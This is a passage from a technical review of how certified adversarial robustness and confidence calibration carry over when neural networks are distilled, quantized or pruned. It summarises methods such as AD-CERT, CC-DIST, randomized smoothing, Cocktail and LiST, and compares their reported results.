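| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than CC-DIST's, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. The gain in certified accuracy is small enough to treat with caution, because researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the evaluation images.

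Melis and colleagues trained both methods themselves and report a much larger gain for AD-CERT, up to 5.40 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 65.20% with AD-CERT and 59.80% with CC-DIST. But CC-DIST's published figure is 64.60%, so most of the gap probably comes from the setup. Melis and colleagues used AD-CERT's settings for both methods and acknowledge that more tuning, including of the teacher, might help CC-DIST.

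In the same comparison, CC-DIST had higher accuracy than AD-CERT under AutoAttack, 69.97% against 68.38%. Its students were therefore harder to verify but not easier to attack, and a stronger verifier might recover some of the difference in certified accuracy. In the CC-DIST experiments, matching features gave higher certified accuracy than matching logits, 64.60% against 63.65%, although the logit loss was not the one AD-CERT uses. I would not conclude from these results that logits are better than features in general.

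### Guarantees based on random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee, for Euclidean perturbations. It classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes the most common answer. If the base network gives the true class with probability p and the runner-up with probability q, the smoothed prediction is safe within

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

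where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The probabilities come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

A guarantee of this kind passes to a student more easily. If the student disagrees with its teacher on at most 5% of the noisy copies, p is at least 0.85 and q at most 0.15, so the student's radius is at least 0.26. Average agreement over the noisy copies is enough, and it can be measured by sampling. But the agreement has to hold at each test image, and sampling the student directly takes no more work than measuring agreement.

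Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, trained students to match a certifiably robust teacher's probabilities on noisy images. The inequality they offer in support is too weak, because even when the student matches the teacher perfectly, it implies only that the student's probability for the true class is at least zero, but the method still works. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 teacher had an average certified radius of 0.550, and three students with other architectures reached 0.554 to 0.564. Training those architectures directly gave 0.516 to 0.551 and took about eight times as long.

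On ImageNet, the teacher limited its student's robustness. A ResNet-18 teacher and its ResNet-50 student both had an average certified radius of 0.684, while a ResNet-50 trained directly reached 0.820. The student's robustness also depends on the type of guarantee its teacher was trained for. When Vaishnavi and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to a teacher trained with deterministic bounds, the teacher's average radius was only 0.064 and its student's was 0.065.

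### No test of compression yet

None of these studies certifies a student much smaller than its teacher, and no published study appears to do so for image classifiers. In AD-CERT and in CC-DIST's main experiments, the teacher and student share the same seven-layer convolutional design. Vaishnavi and colleagues wanted faster training, and when they changed only the network's depth, they used a

 smaller teacher and a larger student, such as ResNet-20 and ResNet-110.

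The closest thing to a compression test is a side experiment with CC-DIST on TinyImageNet, which used an 18-layer residual network as the teacher for the seven-layer student. This teacher was more accurate and more robust than the usual one, but the student's certified accuracy was 26.1%, down from 27.4% with the usual teacher. The deeper teacher was trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

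The outcome of a real test is hard to predict. A smaller student has fewer ReLUs for the verifier to split on, which should make proofs quicker, but it may lack the capacity to be both accurate and smooth. Smoothing also requires running the student on many noisy copies of every image, which uses up much of the computation that compression was meant to save.

### Limiting the student's own Lipschitz constant

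Another approach is to keep the student's Lipschitz constant small while it learns from the teacher. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, did this for controllers, which read the state of a physical system and choose an action. Their teacher is a weighted mixture of two existing controllers, and another network adjusts the weights to the current state. Formal tools could not verify the mixture, so they distilled it into a single, simpler network.

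The student learns to reproduce the teacher's action u at state s by minimising

(squared error between student(s + δ) and u) + λ·(sum of squared weights).

δ is a one-step gradient attack in a random share of the steps and zero in the rest. Both the attack and the weight penalty tend to make the student smoother. The table compares this method with plain distillation. "Safe" is the share of 500 random starting states from which the system stayed within its limits under attack. The Lipschitz figures are product bounds.

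| System | Lipschitz bound, plain | Lipschitz bound, Cocktail | Safe, plain | Safe, Cocktail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 20.5 | 7.6 | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Three-dimensional system | 12.1 | 7.1 | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 126.1 | 72.5 | 92.2% | 96.0% |

The smoother students were also much easier to verify. The verifier replaces the network with polynomials, and a steeper network needs more polynomials of higher degree. For the oscillator, the verifier took 32 minutes to compute a set of states from which Cocktail's student provably keeps the system within its limits, and about 11 hours to do the same for the plain student. In the three-dimensional system, verification of the plain student crashed with a segmentation fault. These proofs cover safety without an attack, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate safety under attack by simulation.

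Unlike LONDON, Cocktail does not use the teacher's norms. It trains the student to match the teacher's actions while pushing down the student's own Lipschitz constant. The teacher mixture has no measured Lipschitz constant, and one of its controllers is a polynomial with no layers to compare. On the cart, the two original controllers have Lipschitz bounds of 304 and 360, so matching either would have made the student several times rougher.

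However, its penalty sets no firm limit. A student built from 1-Lipschitz layers would have one, so its margin at an image would give a guaranteed radius without comparing it with the teacher elsewhere in the ball. Such designs already do well at larger radii. SortNet, which has no teacher, certifies 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* names distillation into Lipschitz networks as future work.

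## Calibration when networks are compressed

A prediction with a guaranteed radius can still be wrong, so anyone relying on a compressed network also needs its confidence to match how often it is right. A student may inherit robustness without calibration, even though both involve the size of the logits. Dividing all the logits by the same positive constant changes the network's confidence but not its predicted class at any input, so it can change calibration while leaving the radius the same.

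### Dividing the logits by two

Suppose a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 10 gives an image the logits 4, 2 and 0. Dividing all its logits by T = 2 has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Confidence | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Margin | 2 | 1 |
| Lipschitz constant | 10 | 5 |
| Guaranteed radius | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Dividing the logits changes calibration but doesn't change any predictions, on clean or attacked inputs. The division makes the classifier underconfident if it is right on 87% of the images that get these logits, but corrects its confidence if it is right on 67% of them.

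A student can therefore match its teacher's Lipschitz constant without increasing its own radius. For example, if the teacher's constant is 10 and the student's is 20, and both have a margin of 2, their radii are 0.14 and 0.07. Halving the student's logits lowers its constant to 10, but also lowers its margin to 1, so its radius stays at 0.07. The student's confidence may end up closer to its accuracy or further from it. If the last layer does the halving, LONDON's loss stays the same, because it leaves that layer out.

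### Searching for the constant that calibrates a network

Dividing the logits of an L-Lipschitz network by a temperature T gives an (L/T)-Lipschitz network, so temperature scaling also rescales the Lipschitz constant. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) turns this link into a training method. It limits the constant during training and looks for the limit at which the best temperature is exactly 1, so that the finished network needs no temperature correction.

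Rescaling a finished network does not reveal this limit, because training under a different limit produces a different function. A CIFAR-10 network with L = 1 is underconfident, and multiplying its logits by about 1.85 calibrates it best, but the best limit for training is about 32. The network with L = 1 classifies only 63% of test images correctly, compared with 87% for L = 32, so lower confidence is enough to calibrate it.

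A tight Lipschitz limit L also caps confidence. Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies two images of different classes, a distance of 2 apart, each with margin m. The gap between the logits must change by 2m from one image to the other, and it can change by at most √2·L·2, so m is at most √2·L. With L = 1, the confidence cannot exceed 0.80 at both images, even if the network is always right.

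Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) searches for the limit as follows:

1. Set aside a tenth of the training images and choose a starting value for L, such as 1.
2. Train for one epoch, then find the temperature T that best fits the network's confidence to the labels of the images set aside.
3. Replace L by L/T and repeat. If L is 40 and T is 1.25, the new limit is 32.
4. When L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, freeze it and train for another 100 epochs on all the images.

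An untrained network is underconfident, so L rises at first. Later the network becomes overconfident and L falls. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other.

The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The Euclidean radius is 0.5 for AutoAttack and 0.14 for certified accuracy. In the last row, the loss subtracts 3 from the true class's logit before the softmax, so training pushes that logit further above the others.

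| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | 4.72 | 0.28 | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99 | 7.67 | 61.88 | – |
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.14 | 23.02 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.17 | 13.46 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.73 | 1.60 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| Fixed L = 128 | 88.55 | 5.51 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST | 86.59 | 0.79 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
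| LiST, wider margins | 76.93 | 1.17 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

LiST has the lowest ECE, but its lead over a fixed limit of 32 may be smaller than it looks. Another table in the paper, apparently for the same setting, gives LiST an ECE of 1.27% and a certified accuracy of 25.78%. It is safer to conclude that LiST finds a limit about as good as the best of the eight fixed limits Chiron and colleagues tried, without training eight networks.

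The smoothest network in the table, at L = 1, is less robust on both measures than the one at L = 4, because the margins shrink by more than the constant does. Adversarial training gives the highest accuracy under attack, but with no guarantee and a high ECE. Chiron and colleagues compare all the networks without temperature scaling, which slightly disadvantages the adversarially trained network, since nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence and a single temperature can correct much of that.

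The calibrating constant depends on the task and the network, which is the most important finding for distillation. The constant was 34.7 on CIFAR-10, 25.0 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and it fell to 5.2 with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Chiron and colleagues state that it does not transfer between architectures or training set-ups. A student usually has a different architecture from its teacher, so copying the constant would probably leave the student miscalibrated even if the teacher were perfectly calibrated. Running LiST on the student itself, with soft labels from the teacher, would avoid this problem, but their experiments include no distillation.

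### What soft labels teach

The argument that distillation improves calibration is based on which predictions minimise cross-entropy. Suppose ten photographs look almost alike, and seven show cats while three show dogs. The right confidence for "cat" is 0.7, but a large network can memorise all ten labels and give each one a confidence near 1.0. If a teacher assigns 0.7 to "cat" for every photograph, the student's loss is lowest when it does the same, so memorising the labels would increase its loss.

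Training a student to match its teacher's probabilities makes it well calibrated only if those probabilities are right. If the teacher assigns a class 0.95, the student's loss is lowest at 0.95, even if that is too high. A student may also learn which class its teacher ranks first without learning how confident to be. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), gives an example of a distilled student that did not inherit its teacher's calibration.

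Most studies of teacher calibration have tested whether it makes students more accurate. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, argued that large teachers can be too overconfident for a student to imitate. After they calibrated the teachers, larger ones produced better students.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, tested 17 teachers on CIFAR-100 with two student designs. They measured each teacher's adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that covers the predicted probabilities of all classes and puts the same number of predictions in each bin. This error explained 92% of the variance in student accuracy for one design and 90% for the other, while the teachers' own accuracy explained only 68% and 56%. These correlations are with student accuracy, so they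 are not evidence that calibration itself transfers.

Kim and colleagues then divided the teachers' logits by 1.5 before distilling, which raised the student's accuracy in 10 of 11 CIFAR-100 teacher-student pairs, by up to 2.17 points. Their explanation is that an overconfident teacher's output partly repeats the hard label. If half of the output does this, and the distillation term has a weight of 0.9, the hard label's effective weight is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the information about other classes gets 0.45.

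That explanation fits overconfidence better than calibration error in general. Dividing one teacher's logits made it slightly underconfident, which raised its adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, yet its student still improved.

### Students copy confidence more readily than accuracy

For two pairs, Kim and colleagues also measured the student's ECE, split into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Adding the overconfident part to accuracy and subtracting the underconfident part gives each network's mean confidence. All numbers in the table are percentages.

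| Teacher and student | Teacher's logits | Teacher: accuracy / confidence / ECE | Student: accuracy / confidence / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 79.4 / 88.7 / 9.3 | 72.7 / 89.6 / 16.9 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Divided by 1.5 | 79.4 / 78.8 / 2.9 | 73.7 / 81.9 / 8.7 |
| WideResNet 40-2, WideResNet 16-2 | Unchanged | 75.6 / 86.8 / 11.2 | 75.3 / 86.5 / 11.1 |
| WideResNet 40-2, WideResNet 16-2 | Divided by 1.5 | 75.6 / 77.5 / 3.0 | 75.9 / 78.0 / 3.6 |

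In every row, the student's mean confidence is within about three points of its teacher's. The WideResNet student is also as accurate as its teacher, so its ECE is about the same. The ShuffleNet student is about as confident as its teacher but 6.7 points less accurate, and its ECE is 7.6 points higher. Correcting the teacher roughly halved this student's ECE, but the accuracy gap left it overconfident.

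If this pattern is general, calibrating the teacher is not enough when the student is much weaker. Such a student needs either a teacher whose predictions are softer than the teacher's accuracy warrants, or a correction to its own predictions. But two pairs are thin evidence, and Kim and colleagues give no ECE for the same students trained on labels alone, so it is unclear whether ordinary distillation improved or worsened their calibration.

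Another approach changes the training images. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, 2023) combines distillation with augmentations such as mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and reports calibrated students on four image datasets. Blended labels keep the student from assigning nearly all its probability to one class, even if the teacher does.

### Distilled language models

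*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measured calibration more directly, in language models. Teachers of seven sizes predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.4% to 0.6%. Students with 198 million parameters were well calibrated on real text when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but overconfident when they learned only from its most likely token.

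The training targets explain the difference. If a teacher assigns 0.6 to "tea" and 0.4 to "coffee", a student trained only on the most likely token always gets "tea" as its target, so its loss is lowest when it assigns "tea" a probability of 1. Training on 128 billion tokens instead of about 4 billion lowered the ECE of students trained on full probabilities and raised it for the others. A student can be badly calibrated when predicting text even if it is perfectly calibrated when predicting its teacher's top choice.

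Calibration can survive compression well when the teacher is calibrated and the student is trained on the teacher's whole output distribution. The teachers in Kim and colleagues' image classification work were much less well calibrated, with ECEs of around 10%.

The confidence that a chat model states in words behaves differently. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. In their experiments the teacher and student are the same model, so there is no compression, but the teacher also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. The teacher's stated confidence is therefore close to 1, and the student learns to state the same confidence without seeing that information.

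With one such method, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 31.0% to 49.1% on science questions, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, although they describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence. However, the model's confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. On tool-use tasks, the chance that a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, since nearly every answer came with the same confidence.

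Their remedy, CaOPD, has the student attempt each question several times and uses its success rate as the confidence to learn. If three of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.375, whatever the teacher's confidence. On the science questions, this lowered ECE from 0.486 to 0.266 with no loss of accuracy. The same method should suit a small student of a large teacher, because it removes the error in the ShuffleNet example, where the student learned the confidence of a more accurate network. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses a stronger teacher to correct a smaller model's estimates of its own reliability.

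### Calibrating the small network against the large one

Huang proposes a method that leaves the small network's weights alone and corrects its output, using only unlabelled data. It has an offline part and a part that runs with each prediction:

1. Run both networks on a set of unlabelled inputs and compute the divergence between their probabilities on each.
2. Choose a threshold that covers most of these divergences. With 99 inputs and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest.
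3. For a new input, collect all probability distributions whose divergence from the small network's output is within the threshold.
4. Find the lowest and highest probability of each class in this set, and move the same fraction of the way up from the lowest for every class, so that the results add up to 1.

For instance, if three classes have ranges of 0.5–0.9, 0.1–0.4 and 0–0.1, the lowest values add up to 0.6, which is 0.4 short of 1, and the widths add up to 0.8. Moving halfway up each range adds the missing 0.4 and gives 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05.

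The set in step 3 contains the large network's distribution with at least the chosen probability if the new input comes from the same source as the unlabelled ones. Huang tested this on three CIFAR-10 classes, with a ResNet-18 as the large network and a VGG as the small one, and on a language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. ECE fell by about 4 points on the images and 5 on the sentences, without loss of accuracy. On the language task, the guarantee also held when the small network had quantized weights.

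However, the guarantee covers agreement with the large network, not correctness. If the large network is overconfident, the set will usually contain an overconfident distribution. The single distribution from step 4 has no guarantee. Huang compares the method with the uncorrected network and with a low-compute Bayesian approximation, but not with temperature scaling of the small network, the obvious alternative. That temperature could also be fitted without labels, by choosing the value that brings the small network's probabilities closest to the large network's.

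### Pruned and quantized models

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, quantized eight language models to 4 bits by several methods and tested them on nine benchmarks. Depending on the method, expected calibration error (ECE) was worse than at full precision in 58% to 67% of the 72 model-benchmark combinations. If quantization had no systematic effect, ECE would be expected to worsen in about half of them. Accuracy worsened in 76% to 85%, so quantization harmed calibration less consistently than accuracy. These percentages don't measure how much ECE rose.

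Quantization can change a model's confidence substantially without changing its answer. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the full-precision model assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to two options, and the quantized model assigns 0.95 and 0.05. They also show that the top option stays the same if quantization changes every option's logit by less than half the gap between the top two. In this example the original logit gap is only 0.04, so a tiny error in the other direction would have changed the answer.

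Quantization software uses sample texts, confusingly called calibration data, to decide how to round the weights. Yang and colleagues tried choosing texts on which the full-precision model was least certain. This helped preserve that model's decisions about whether a question was answerable, but did little to reduce ECE. With half the texts chosen this way, ECE was worse than at full precision in 58.3% of combinations, the same share as with ordinary Wikipedia text.

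Pruning can also disturb calibration while accuracy stays stable. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 32 or 36 layers each, starting with the layers that changed their input least. Accuracy often stayed about the same. For Llama-2, removing eight layers lowered it from 43.4% to 43.0% on a set of hard science questions. Calibration often got worse, and it sometimes fluctuated as more layers were removed.

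Some of that fluctuation may be chance. One of the eight datasets has only 277 yes/no examples. On a dataset that small, even a perfectly calibrated model with confidence spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.04, using bins 0.1 wide. But chance would not explain a consistent rise in ECE as more layers are removed.

### Robust training and unfamiliar data

Adversarial training made calibration worse in Chiron and colleagues' experiments, where ECE was 7.67% after PGD training and 4.72% after ordinary training. They also cite a 2022 paper by Grabinski and colleagues titled *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. The two findings may be compatible. Chiron and colleagues' figures imply that the PGD-trained network was less confident on average than the ordinary one (94.6% against 97.7%), but its accuracy was 6 points lower, so the gap between confidence and accuracy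 was wider. A student that copies a robust teacher's confidence could inherit this gap, and could widen it if the student is less accurate than the teacher.

A well-calibrated model can also become poorly calibrated when the data change. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on chemistry questions. ECE was 0.599 with ordinary on-policy distillation and 0.358 with CaOPD, so even the CaOPD model was far from calibrated. Huang's guarantee holds only when new inputs resemble the old ones, and the thesis leaves other cases to future work. Kim and colleagues measured their students' calibration only on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. A useful next step would be to choose a student's temperature on clean images and then measure its ECE on corrupted ones.

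### Correcting confidence afterwards

Whether calibration transfers is a less pressing question than whether robustness does, because temperature scaling can correct overconfidence whatever its cause. It requires fitting only one number on some labelled data, and it adds almost no computation when the network runs. The compressed network needs its own temperature, and *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) shows the effect of reusing the old one. The paper studies models that answer questions about images and save computation by discarding parts of the image, which leaves the weights unchanged but affects confidence in a similar way to compressing the network.

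On yes/no questions about which objects an image contains, reusing the full model's temperature left two of four pruned versions with ECEs of 0.178 and 0.124. It raised the ECEs of the other two from below 0.01 to about 0.04. Fitting a separate temperature to each pruned version brought all four ECEs to 0.07 or less.

Temperature scaling cannot repair the ranking of answers by confidence. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. In the full image model, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 80% of the time. In one pruned version this fell to 67%, and no temperature changed it. A correction that also used the predicted answer brought the figure to at least 81% for every version. It worked because most errors were "no" answers about objects that were present,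 and it depends on the yes/no format.

A single temperature also can't undo changes that differ from input to input, or restore an answer that compression has changed. Turning the quantized model's 0.95 and 0.05 back into 0.51 and 0.49 would require dividing its logits by more than 70, which would also flatten its probabilities on every other input. After compressing a classifier, one should therefore refit the temperature and then check separately whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. There is no comparably simple correction for lost robustness.
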